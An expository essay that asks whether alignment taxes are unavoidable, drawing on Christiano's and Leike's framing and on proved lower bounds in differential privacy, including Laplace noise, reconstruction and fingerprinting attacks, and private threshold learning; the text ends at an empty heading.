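# Are alignment taxes unavoidable? The evidence from differential privacy

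## What is an alignment tax, and what does differential privacy have to do with it?

An alignment tax is the performance, money, computing power or time that a developer gives up to make an AI system do what people intend and avoid serious harm, compared with a system that meets no such requirement. Researchers disagree about whether some alignment tax is unavoidable. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for using personal data without exposing any one person, raises a similar question about the minimum usefulness a system must lose to meet the standard. Mathematicians have proved the answer for many tasks.

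### The alignment tax

Wiktionary dates the first recorded use of *alignment tax* to "Current work in AI alignment", a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He used the term fairly narrowly. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano's post about the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah observed that the overview slide shows the tax as applying to alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing) and not to competence (getting it to be good at whatever it tries). Later writers have used the term more loosely, often including the cost of content restrictions.

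An alignment tax can range from zero to total. If it is zero, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If it is total, aligning the system makes it useless, so a developer has to choose between an unaligned AI and no AI.

Christiano distinguished between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. Companies and governments can pay it by holding a system back until it is aligned, even though a riskier one is ready. Researchers can reduce it by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding more efficient ways to align the kinds that companies already build. If research can't reduce the tax below some minimum, somebody will always have to persuade or compel developers to pay it. Otherwise, enough research will solve the problem of willingness to pay.

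Most of the evidence on alignment taxes comes from language models, which developers build in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a neural network adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model has a lot of knowledge and skill, but it only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. In the second stage, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. People also compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful output. It changes the same internal numbers that pretraining set, so it can disturb abilities unrelated to harm.

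Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI at the time, divided the burdens of this process into three taxes in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. There is a performance tax if the aligned model scores lower on some capability than the unaligned pretrained model. Development taxes are the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 in this way, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself, and that most of this sum would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could get a fairly good result in three because it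 could reuse data and code.

A drop of two points on a test is hard to compare with a salary bill, so Leike proposed converting lost performance into computing power. If the aligned model can get back to the old score Z by using T% more computation when answering, the tax is T%. It could use the extra computation for best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and some procedure picks the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to match the unaligned model's single answer, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%.

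In his other example, Leike supposed that the aligned model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks and calculated the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. A reader pointed out that the correct figure is 30%. The model produces four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, so the total is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original work. Leike counted all four answers as extra, but the unaligned model would also have had to produce one. In general, if a share f of tasks needs best-of-n, the tax is f × (n − 1).

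The conversion is useful, but it assumes that more computation can recover the lost performance, which isn't always true. A model that has learned to refuse a certain kind of harmless request will refuse it every time, so no finite T can express the loss.

How much a tax matters also depends on who bears it. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch to a cheaper rival. He was far less worried about a tax on AI systems that do alignment research. If that work would cost 1% of the next model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%, which a developer might well accept.

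### Differential privacy

Exact statistics about groups can reveal facts about individuals. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, give the example of a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000. It then hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Neither average reveals Rick's salary on its own, but anyone who has both can multiply 26 by 505,000, subtract 25 times 500,000, and learn that he earns $630,000. If the company had added a little random error to both averages, nobody could tell how much of the change came from Rick's salary and how much from the error.

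Adding random error is easy enough. The difficulty is in saying how much protection a given amount of it provides. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a paper from 2006, supplied the definition that the field now uses. Take a dataset, and take a second dataset that differs from it in one person's data. The two are neighbours. (Some authors let neighbours differ by adding or removing a person, others by exchanging one person's record for another. An exchange amounts to one removal plus one addition, so switching convention can change the numbers by a factor of two.) Now run the same randomised procedure on both datasets. The procedure is differentially private if every possible result is almost as likely from one as from the other. In symbols, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all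 neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The probabilities here come only from the procedure's random choices. The definition makes no assumption about an attacker's prior knowledge or computing power.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far one person's data can shift the odds. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann is in the dataset. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, the published result can multiply the odds that she is by at most e, about 2.7, so the attacker's confidence can rise to at most 73%. With ε = 0.1, it can rise to at most 52.5%. Harvard lecture slides, *Introduction to Differential Privacy (cont.)*, give 0.01 to 1 as the range experts typically recommend for a good guarantee.

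Pure differential privacy sets δ (delta) to zero, while approximate differential privacy allows a small positive δ. A procedure that publishes each person's full record with probability δ satisfies the inequality even with ε = 0. With 10,000 people and δ = 1/10,000, it exposes one person's full record per run on average. Dwork and colleagues reject this kind of "lottery" and want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

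The guarantee deliberately covers only the harm that comes from including a particular person's data. If a differentially private medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that Rick smokes may raise his premiums. Rick is worse off, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so by this definition he has suffered no loss of privacy. Dwork and Roth (2014) defend this choice in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, arguing that a useful study is supposed to teach people about the population.

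The simplest case is a count. Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its 10,000 patients have a certain disease, and the true number is 130. It can add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The distribution's one setting, its scale, equals the average size of the error. For a count, a scale of 1/ε is enough to guarantee ε-differential privacy.

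To see why, suppose that Ann has the disease and that the clinic publishes 133. With Ann in the data, the true count is 130, so the noise must have been 3, which has a likelihood proportional to e^(−3ε). Without Ann, the true count is 129, so the noise must have been 4, which has a likelihood proportional to e^(−4ε). The ratio is e^ε, the most the definition permits. The ratio stays within that limit for any other published number, because removing one person changes the true count by at most one.

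At ε = 1 the scale is 1. The published figure is off by 1 on average, and about 95% of the time it lies within 3 of the truth, between 127 and 133. At ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, the average error is 10, and the 95% range runs from about 100 to about 160. Reducing ε tenfold therefore increases the error tenfold. But the error does not grow with the number of patients. A national health service that published a count of 130,000 at ε = 0.1 would also be off by about 10, which is less than 0.01% of the count.

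These guarantees weaken as releases accumulate. If the clinic published its count a hundred times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the results. Most of the noise would cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.14 of a patient, small enough to reveal the exact count. Dwork and colleagues prove that when several private procedures run on the same people's data, the combined release is private with an ε no larger than the sum of the separate ones. A hundred releases at ε = 1 therefore carry a guarantee of only ε = 100, which is almost no protection. The rule applies even to two hospitals that share some patients and don't know about each other's publications. The clinic can also use the rule to set a privacy budget. If it wants a total of ε = 1 and has ten counts to publish, it can give each of them 0.1, and each will then be off by 10 on average instead of 1. Further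 analysis of a published number uses none of the budget, provided that the analyst does not go back to the original data.

### What "unavoidable" can mean

The clinic could instead have used randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s in which each person randomises his own answer before handing it over. For ε = 1, each patient reports his true status with probability 73% and the opposite with probability 27%. The clinic knows these probabilities and can correct for them when it adds up the answers. With 10,000 patients, the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 96, compared with about 1.4 for Laplace noise, even though both methods satisfy differential privacy at the same ε.

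Someone who knew only about randomised response might measure its error and report that privacy at ε = 1 means an error of nearly a hundred patients for the clinic. The measurement would be sound, but most of the error would be avoidable. Dwork and Roth describe differential privacy as "a definition, not an algorithm". For any task and any ε, many procedures meet that definition, and some are more accurate than others.

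(Randomised response does offer something in return. No one ever has to hold the true answers, whereas Laplace noise requires a clinic that patients trust with them. Fioretto and colleagues call these the local and the central model. If the patients trust nobody, the Laplace figure is not available to them and the comparison is unfair.)

People who call an alignment tax unavoidable may mean only that all of today's methods impose one. Measurements can establish that, but they can quickly go out of date. Leike reports that when OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, the model got worse at some question-answering and translation tests, and that most of the loss went away once the company mixed pretraining text into the later training. The loss was therefore due largely to the first training method.

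A stronger claim is that every method of a certain kind must reduce performance, such as every method in which people scramble their own answers, or every method that trains a finished language model to refuse. Supporting such a claim requires an argument about what all methods of that kind have in common, not just more test scores. Even if the argument is sound, a different kind of method might avoid the loss, as a trusted clinic avoids the error of randomised response.

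The strongest claim is that every possible system must incur an alignment tax, including systems nobody has thought of. Proving this requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no method can have less than a certain error, or use less than a certain amount of data. A record of failed attempts is not enough, because the next attempt may succeed.

Dwork and colleagues give a short argument of this type. Any dataset of n people can be turned into any other by exchanging one person at a time, in at most n steps. Each step can change the probability of any output of a private procedure by a factor of at most about e^ε, so all the steps together can change it by at most about e^(nε). If ε is far smaller than 1/n, that factor is close to 1, so the procedure gives nearly the same answers whatever the data contain, and its answers are useless. Because the argument relies only on the definition of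 differential privacy, and not on Laplace noise or any other technique, it also covers procedures that do not exist yet. The result is weak, since it rules out useful answers only at extreme levels of privacy, but researchers have proved far sharper limits for many particular tasks.

Suppose we score every possible system for safety (or privacy) and for usefulness. The trade-off frontier consists of the systems that cannot gain on one score without losing on the other. At ε = 1, randomised response with a trusted clinic is well inside the frontier, and the clinic can gain accuracy without losing privacy by switching to Laplace noise. The unavoidable tax of a safety requirement is the difference in usefulness between the best system of any kind and the best system that meets the requirement. This difference can't be negative, because the systems that meet the requirement are a subset of all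 systems, but it can be zero if one of the most useful systems is also safe. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of the tax from the fact that safety is a constraint.

A measured cost, unlike an unavoidable one, is the gap between two systems that somebody has built, and neither needs to be on the frontier. If the safe system is poorly designed, the measured cost overstates the unavoidable cost. If the unsafe system is poorly designed, the measured cost may understate the unavoidable cost or even be negative, meaning that the safe system is better on both safety and performance. Alignment training sometimes raised benchmark scores, which Leike called a negative performance tax. A negative measured cost is compatible with a positive unavoidable cost at a frontier that neither system has reached.

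Differential privacy is a fair test case because its rule is precise enough for mathematicians to prove what losses it makes unavoidable, and because it has been used and refined for nearly two decades, since 2006. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it a relatively mature technology and notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed it. We can therefore ask how close real systems have come to the proved limits, and whether the losses people complained about were unavoidable or came from a poor choice of method.

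The comparison is inexact. Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and against every attacker, however well informed. Developers usually judge an aligned model by its behaviour on a sample of test prompts, which is a much weaker requirement and may well carry a smaller tax. A bigger obstacle is that alignment has no agreed counterpart to the inequality that defines differential privacy. Proving a lower bound requires an exact statement of the requirement, so anyone who wants to prove that an alignment tax is unavoidable must first propose a definition of alignment, and the importance of the result will depend on that definition.

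## How much error does privacy make unavoidable?

With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the clinic's published count is off by 10 patients on average. Another method might do better, but researchers can prove a limit on how accurate any method can be. The simplest proof covers a single count, and harder ones cover large numbers of counts, where the unavoidable error is much larger.

### One count

Suppose the clinic's managers want the published figure to be close to the truth. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 keeps the error within about 30 patients 95% of the time. Could another method keep it within 10 just as reliably?

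Imagine two versions of the clinic's data. In the first, 130 patients have the disease. In the second, 29 more do, for a total of 159. The halfway point is 144.5. Suppose a method's error is below 14.5 at least 95% of the time on any dataset. Then the published figure is above 144.5 at most 5% of the time when the true count is 130, and at least 95% of the time when it is 159. A figure above 144.5 is therefore at least 19 times as likely with the second dataset as with the first.

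No private method can do that. The two datasets are 29 changes apart and, as in Dwork and colleagues' argument, those changes together can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^(29 × 0.1), or about 18.2, which is less than the required 19.

In general, suppose a method may fail with probability β and its error is otherwise below k/2. For two datasets whose counts differ by k, the same reasoning requires (1 − β)/β ≤ e^(kε), which rearranges to

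k ≥ ln((1 − β)/β) / ε.

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, k must be at least 29.4, so no method can guarantee an error below about 14 patients with 95% confidence. The formula does not include the total number of patients, so the limit is the same for a village clinic and a national health service.

A third dataset narrows the gap between 14 and the 30 that Laplace noise achieves. Suppose the three true counts are 94, 130 and 166, and a method has an error below 18 at least 95% of the time. On the middle dataset, it must publish a figure near 130 with probability at least 95%. On the dataset with a count of 166, it must publish a figure near 166 with the same probability. The two datasets are 36 changes apart, which can shrink that probability by a factor of at most e^3.6, so the method must also publish a figure near 166 at least 2.6% of the time on the middle dataset. The same goes for figures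 near 94. These probabilities add up to slightly more than 100%, which is impossible, so the best guarantee for this count lies between 18 and 30 patients. Allowing a small δ hardly helps, since a δ of one in a million adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the probabilities in the two-dataset argument.

An unavoidable error of 14 people is trivial in a count of 130,000 and serious in a count of 20. In *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups*, Fitzsimons (2026) allows error proportional to each group's size and uses the extra noise to protect people in large groups more strongly. The formula above suggests that if k can grow in proportion to the group's size n, ε can shrink roughly as 1/n. Fitzsimons constructs a method that achieves this rate, using a close relative of approximate differential privacy, and proves with a two-count argument that no method can improve on it.

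### Many counts under pure differential privacy

Most data releases contain many numbers. Suppose that a genetic study records which of d = 10,000 genetic markers each of its n participants has, and that the researchers want to publish the share of participants with each marker, with an error of at most α = 0.01, or one percentage point. How many participants does the study need?

If a total privacy budget of ε = 1 is split evenly across 10,000 markers, each marker gets 0.0001, and Laplace noise then throws off each count by 10,000 people on average. Keeping that error to 1% of participants requires a million participants. In general, the number of participants n must be about d/(εα), where d is the number of markers and α is the error as a fraction of n.

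This is more than a weakness of splitting the budget, and the proof extends the argument from three datasets to a vast number. *Packing Lower Bounds*, a set of lecture slides (Ullman, 2017), summarises the strategy as finding many datasets that are close together but whose answers are far apart. The proof starts with a dataset in which nobody has any marker. For each of the 2^10,000 possible marker profiles, it creates a new dataset by giving that profile to m of the participants and leaving everyone else unchanged. Any two of these datasets differ by m/n in the share for at least one marker. If m/n is more than 2α, no set of published figures can be accurate for both.

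Suppose the method gives accurate answers at least half the time. Run it on the original dataset, where nobody has any marker. Every new dataset is m changes away, so the method must produce accurate answers for each of them with probability at least ½e^(−mε). These events cannot overlap, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

2^d × ½e^(−mε) ≤ 1.

So m must be at least about 0.69d/ε, or 6,900 people at ε = 1. Because m need only be slightly more than 2αn, the study needs at least 347,000 participants. *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) gives an algorithm for which 2 million are enough, after converting its accuracy scale to percentages. Researchers usually drop constant factors and say that pure differential privacy needs about d/(εα) people, which here is 1,000,000.

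The proof fails if δ is above zero. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017), a tutorial on the theory, shows that after m changes the additive term can grow to m·e^(mε)·δ, and once this exceeds 1 the guarantee is empty. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a billion, the argument doesn't work for datasets that differ by more than about 20 people, and the datasets in the proof above differ by thousands. Approximate differential privacy might therefore require much less error, and proving a lower bound on that error takes a different method.

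### Rebuilding a database from its answers

In 2003, three years before differential privacy was defined, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a much weaker requirement. They asked how accurately a database could answer many questions before somebody could work out almost everything in it. Their results contain no ε or δ. Ullman (2017) points out in *Reconstruction Attacks* that these results limit any private algorithm, not just differentially private ones.

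Suppose a polling company knows whether each of 10,000 voters supports party A or party B. An attacker knows everything else about these voters, such as their ages and addresses. The attacker can ask how many people in a group support party A, but can only use these characteristics to define the group. No question names anyone, and the company adds some error to every answer.

First suppose the attacker can ask about every possible group, and each answer is within 500 (5% of the voters) of the truth. The attacker looks for any list of preferences that matches every answer to within 500. At least one such list exists, because the true list does this. The attacker may find another list, but it can't differ much from the true one.

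To see why, suppose the attacker's list wrongly assigns g supporters of A to B. These voters form a group, so the attacker has asked about them. The true answer is g, but the list implies an answer of 0. The published answer is within 500 of both, so g is at most 1,000. Likewise, the list wrongly assigns at most 1,000 supporters of B to A. The attacker therefore gets at least 8,000 of the 10,000 voters right. In general, an error of αn in the answers allows at most 4αn mistakes in the list.

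A differentially private method with ε = 1 and δ = 0 would prevent this, because an attacker who starts at even odds about any one voter can reach at most 73% confidence.

The attack needs 2^10,000 questions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so nobody will carry it out. The need for so many questions is partly unavoidable. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) notes that the company could discard a random half of its voters, answer from the other half, and scale up the results. It could then answer an exponential number of questions to within 5%. The attacker would still have to guess about the discarded voters, so could expect to get only about 75% right overall.

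The attack in Dinur and Nissim's other theorem needs only about as many questions as there are people, but it requires more accurate answers, with errors below a small multiple of √n, which is 100 for our poll. The attacker asks about random groups, each of which includes any given voter with probability one half. Suppose that a candidate list is wrong about 2,000 voters. In a random group, some of the mistakes make the implied count too high and others make it too low, so they partly cancel, typically leaving a discrepancy of about ½√2,000, or 22. If the errors in the answers are small enough compared with this, each question has a good chance of ruling out the list. The chance that no question rules it out shrinks exponentially with the number of questions, fast enough to rule out every bad list even though the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of people.

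An attacker doesn't have to check the lists one by one either. Linear programming, a standard technique, can quickly find a solution in which each voter's support for party A can be a fraction, and the attacker then rounds each fraction to 0 or 1. Cohen and colleagues add that the attack can still work quickly if about a quarter of the answers are arbitrarily wrong. An attacker with unlimited computing time needs only 51% of the answers to be accurate.

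The figure of √n matters because ordinary sampling error is about the same size. If the 10,000 voters are a random sample of the country, chance alone shifts the number of A supporters by about 50. Noise well below that would hardly affect conclusions about the country, but it can't protect the respondents if the polling company answers 10,000 varied questions.

Diffix, a family of commercial systems, is designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theorem suggests is necessary, but Cohen and others have attacked it successfully. The theorem doesn't apply to every set of questions, though. If the company publishes only a histogram, in which each person falls into exactly one category, differential privacy is possible with an error far below √n.

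Privacy therefore requires error of order √n for many sets of questions, but that much error isn't always enough. The company that discarded half its voters would prevent the attacker from rebuilding the whole database, but its answers could expose every voter it kept. For the genetic study, we need a proof that rules out smaller breaches of privacy.

### Tracing one person

Before the first version of *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2018) appeared in 2014, the best algorithm for publishing d averages under approximate differential privacy needed about √d people for a fixed error such as one third. The best lower bound was only about log d, which is roughly how many people a random sample needs to be representative on every attribute, even without privacy. It was therefore possible that a better algorithm could provide approximate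 differential privacy with almost no extra people.

They settled the question with an idea from the film industry. Suppose a distributor sends a film to n customers and wants to trace pirated copies. It shoots each of d scenes from two slightly different angles, 0 and 1, and gives each customer a different pattern of angles. Pirates may compare their copies and splice them together to disguise the source, but if they all have angle 1 in some scene, the pirated film must have angle 1 there too. A fingerprinting code is a way of choosing the patterns, together with a procedure that identifies at least one pirate from the pirated film and almost never implicates an innocent customer. Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced these codes in the 1990s, and Gábor Tardos later showed that about n² scenes are enough for n customers.

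In the genetic study, the participants correspond to the customers and the markers to the scenes. The pirated film corresponds to the list of published averages, each rounded to 0 or 1. If every participant has a marker, its true average is 1, so any published figure with an error below one half rounds to 1, just as the pirated film must show the angle that all the pirates have. The tracing procedure can then use the rounded averages to identify a participant.

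Privacy makes this impossible. There are n participants, so the procedure must name at least one of them, say Ann, with probability at least 1/(2n). If we replace Ann's data with someone else's, then with ε = 1 and δ = 1/(10n) the procedure must still name her with probability at least (1/(2n) − 1/(10n))/e, which is about 0.15/n. But Ann is no longer in the data, and a good fingerprinting code names people outside the data far less often than that. So no private method can publish even crude averages of d markers unless the study has at least about √d people.

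The square root comes from comparing a signal with random noise. Suppose the markers' frequencies in the population vary widely, and let p_j be the frequency of marker j. Let a_j be the published average for that marker, and let x_j be 1 if a person has it and 0 otherwise. The person's score is the sum of a_j(x_j − p_j) over all d markers. If the person was not in the study, the score averages zero, with a typical spread of at most about 0.4√d.

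Participants' scores are higher because they helped to determine the averages. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) gives a short version of the fingerprinting lemma, which explains this. If the published average is always within 2/5 of the true one, each marker adds at least 1/10 on average to the participants' combined score. An algorithm could avoid this by always publishing ½, but ½ would be badly wrong when everyone has the marker.

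With 10,000 markers, the participants' combined score is therefore at least 1,000 on average, while an outsider's score is typically about 40 away from zero. In a study of 10 people, the average participant scores at least 100 and stands out. In a study of 1,000 people, the lemma guarantees an average of only 1, which is too small to distinguish from random variation. For a participant's score to look like an outsider's, as privacy requires, n must be at least of order √d.

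These arguments use a permitted error of around one third and ε = 1. Bun and colleagues extend them to smaller errors by padding the data. Suppose a method has an error of 1% on datasets of 10,000 people. If we add 9,700 made-up records with no markers to the records of 300 real people, an error of 1% is 100 people, or a third of the real ones. The method therefore gives averages for the 300 people to within one third, so the limit for 300 people applies. Copying records extends the arguments to smaller ε. If a method is private at ε = 0.1 and we give it ten copies of each person's record, it protects each person at about ε = 1, in a dataset with a tenth as many people. Together, these steps show that the study needs about √d/(εα) people, apart from logarithmic factors.

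Steinke and Ullman worked out the effect of δ as well, and obtained

n ≥ constant × √(d·log(1/δ)) / (εα).

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, very nearly achieves this. One participant can change each of the 10,000 marker counts by one. If the counts are treated as the coordinates of a point, the point moves a distance of √10,000 = 100, by Pythagoras's theorem. The Gaussian noise needed on each count is proportional to this distance, whereas splitting a pure budget requires noise proportional to 10,000. Gaussian noise can't satisfy pure differential privacy, because far enough into the tails of the bell curve, the ratio between the two probabilities exceeds any fixed limit. A positive δ allows for those rare results.

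For 10,000 markers, ε = 1 and an error of one percentage point, the formulas give the following numbers of participants, leaving out constant factors.

| Requirement | Formula | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Pure differential privacy | d/(εα) | 1,000,000 |
| Approximate, ignoring logarithms | √d/(εα) | 10,000 |
| Approximate, with δ = one in a billion | √(d·log(1/δ))/(εα) | 46,000 |
| Accurate sample of the population, no privacy | log(d)/α² | 92,000 |

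Insisting on δ = 0 therefore greatly increases the number of people required here. Approximate differential privacy may require few extra people if the researchers want to know about the population and not just the participants, because they need a sample of roughly 92,000 anyway. With a million markers and an error of ten percentage points, however, sampling requires only about 1,400 people, while approximate differential privacy requires 10,000, even before including the factor for δ.

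Tracing reveals less than rebuilding a database does, but it can still do harm. If everyone in a study has a certain disease, anyone who learns that Ann took part also learns her diagnosis. Vadhan reports that the US National Institutes of Health took summary statistics for some genomic datasets offline because of tracing attacks on exact statistics.

### Why the limits hold, and what they leave open

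All these proofs rely on a definition that protects every person in every dataset. This lets the mathematician choose awkward data, such as a study in which thousands of participants have identical markers. A rule that protected people only in typical datasets might permit more accurate methods, and these arguments wouldn't rule them out. (The choice of data need not be bizarre, though. Bun and colleagues prove the √d limit even for people drawn at random from a population whose markers are independent of one another.)

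The proofs also need an exact measure of accuracy, and the choice of measure can change the limit or remove it. If an error of 50 percentage points is acceptable, the researchers can publish 50% for every marker without looking at the data. Similarly, Fitzsimons found that when the permitted error for a count is as large as the count itself, always publishing ½ meets the standard with perfect privacy.

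The unavoidable error also depends on whether the researchers care about the average error over all 10,000 markers or the largest one. *Privately Answering Counting Queries with Generalized Gaussian Mechanisms* (2020) reports that known methods are optimal for average error up to a constant factor. For the largest error, ordinary Gaussian noise adds a factor of √(log d), about 3 for our study. Steinke and Ullman's more elaborate method reduces this to √(log log d), about 1.5. The 2020 paper narrowed the remaining gap but did not quite close it.

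For a given definition of privacy and measure of error, the limits apply to all algorithms, including those that add noise, generate synthetic records or use unlimited computing power. Algorithms that must run in a reasonable time may face stricter limits. Vadhan describes algorithms that can accurately answer far more than n² counting questions under approximate differential privacy, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast algorithm can do this for arbitrary questions, so the unavoidable error in practice may be much larger than the theoretical minimum.

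A lower bound is most informative when a known method comes close to it. The old bound of log d was correct, but for a million attributes it required only about 14 people, while the best known algorithm needed about 1,000, so it was little help in estimating how many people a private algorithm must have. Bun and colleagues proved that the known algorithm was already nearly optimal, so there was little point in looking for a much better one.

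Fingerprinting is the most widely used way to prove limits on approximate differential privacy, but many problems still lack suitable lower bounds, according to *Smooth Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Algorithms via Padding-and-Permuting Fingerprinting Codes* by Peter, Tsfadia and Ullman. Some known bounds also become useless once the permitted error passes a threshold. Researchers still use fingerprinting, as in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (November 2026), which proves a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate an average when each person contributes several records.

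Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 raises the 95% limit for a single count from about 1.5 people to about 15, and multiplies the number of participants the genetic study needs by ten. The formulas give the least that the clinic or the researchers must lose at each level of protection, but they don't determine what ε should be. Whether the protection is worth that loss depends on how much harm a disclosure would do and what people will use the figures for.

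## When does privacy make learning impossible, and when does it cost almost nothing?

With enough participants, the genetic study can publish its averages privately and as accurately as its researchers want. For some other tasks, no amount of data is enough. For others, the loss of accuracy from privacy is smaller than ordinary sampling error, and for at least one, privacy improves the results.

### Learning a cut-off

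Suppose a disease raises the level of a certain protein in the blood, and everyone above some cutoff has the disease. A clinic doesn't know the cutoff, but it has readings from a sample of patients and knows which of them are ill. It wants to publish a rule for diagnosing new patients. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a threshold.

Without privacy, this is one of the easiest problems in machine learning. The clinic can publish the lowest reading among its ill patients as the cut-off. The rule then errs only on ill people whose readings lie between the true cut-off and the published one. If such people made up 1% of the population, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 patients are enough for an error below 1% with 95% confidence, no matter how finely the instrument measures.

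This method isn't private, because the published cut-off is one patient's exact reading. The clinic could add noise to the cut-off, but if nearly all the readings lie between 7.0001 and 7.0002, an error of 0.01 makes the rule useless. On a continuous scale, nearly all the readings might lie in an arbitrarily small interval, so any fixed amount of noise could be too much.

More ingenious methods fail too. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2019), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that no algorithm with approximate differential privacy can learn thresholds over an infinite range of readings, even if it only has to be roughly accurate. (The "PAC" in the title stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC learner must, with high probability, find a rule with a small error, and must do so whatever the distribution of the data.)

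Bhatia and Glasgow, in *ALT Highlights*, explain the proof for the simpler case in which the learner must publish a cut-off. Suppose there are 100 patients, and the 50 with the highest readings are ill. A useful learner must usually put the cut-off between the lowest reading and the highest. If it does this at least half the time, one of the 99 gaps between neighbouring readings must contain the cut-off at least 0.5% of the time. The position of this gap might depend on the readings. But Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that every large enough structure must contain, guarantees a large set of possible readings for which the position is always the same. Suppose it is the gap between the 40th and 41st patients.

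Now suppose the other 98 patients stay fixed, with a wide empty stretch in the middle, and the 40th and 41st patients can be put together in any of 250 separate places within it. Wherever the pair is, the learner must put the cut-off between them at least 0.5% of the time. Any two of these datasets differ in only two patients, so at ε = 0.1 the learner must also put the cut-off in each of the other 249 places at least 0.41% of the time. These probabilities add up to more than 100%, which is impossible.

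Unlike the packing proof for the genetic study, this argument still works with a small δ, because its datasets differ by only two people.

Alon and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the learner may publish any rule, including one that isn't a cut-off. They show that on a suitable set of readings, the learner's chance of calling a new patient ill must jump at one particular patient's reading. If that reading changes, the jump moves with it. Someone who could run the learner many times on the same data could then find the reading by binary search.

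The clinic could avoid the impossibility result in three ways. It could round every reading to one of 100,000 values, which makes private learning possible, although the rounded data will be useless if almost everyone falls between two neighbouring values. Bhatia and Glasgow note that if the clinic already knows how readings are distributed in the population, it can privately learn any class of rules that is learnable without privacy. It could also keep the rule secret and only answer questions about individual patients. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) describes earlier work showing that this kind of private prediction avoids the impossibility result, under an assumption about the distribution of the data. The theorem therefore applies to a learner that must publish its rule and must work for every possible distribution.

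### How quickly the cost grows

Real instruments and computers have a finite number of possible readings. For N possible readings, Alon and colleagues prove that a private learner needs at least on the order of log\* N examples. Log\* N (pronounced "log star") is the number of times you have to take the logarithm of N before the result is 1 or less. Taking base-2 logarithms of 2^65536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, gives 65,536, then 16, 4, 2 and 1, so its log\* is 5. The log\* of 100,000 is also 5. The bound grows this slowly because the proof uses Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees even a modest set with a regular pattern only when the range of readings is immense.

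The lower bound means that making the instrument more precise hardly affects the number of patients required, although five may not be enough because the bound omits a constant factor. Under pure differential privacy, the requirement instead grows with log N, which is 65,536 for the larger scale.

Researchers took about a decade to find an algorithm that came close to the lower bound. The first good algorithm for approximate differential privacy needed on the order of 8^(log\* N) examples, and later ones needed 2^(log\* N) and then (log\* N)^1.5. *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reviews these results and presents an algorithm that needs about log\* N. When log\* N is 5, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, these come to 32,768, 32, 11 and 5 examples. An estimate of how many examples privacy requires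 would have been several thousand times too high if it had been based on the first algorithm.

The same work also shows that a lower bound for one technique may not apply to the task itself. The first algorithm relied on a general tool for private optimisation, which researchers also used to learn halfspaces, the version of thresholds for data with several measurements per patient. Cohen and colleagues proved that any private version of this tool must have an error that grows like 2^(log\* T), where T is the number of possible solutions. They concluded that a substantially better private learner for halfspaces would need fundamentally new tools, if one existed at all. Researchers later found one, and by October 2026 the best known algorithm needed a number of examples proportional to log\* N, apart from smaller factors and its dependence on the number of measurements.

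### The mistake game

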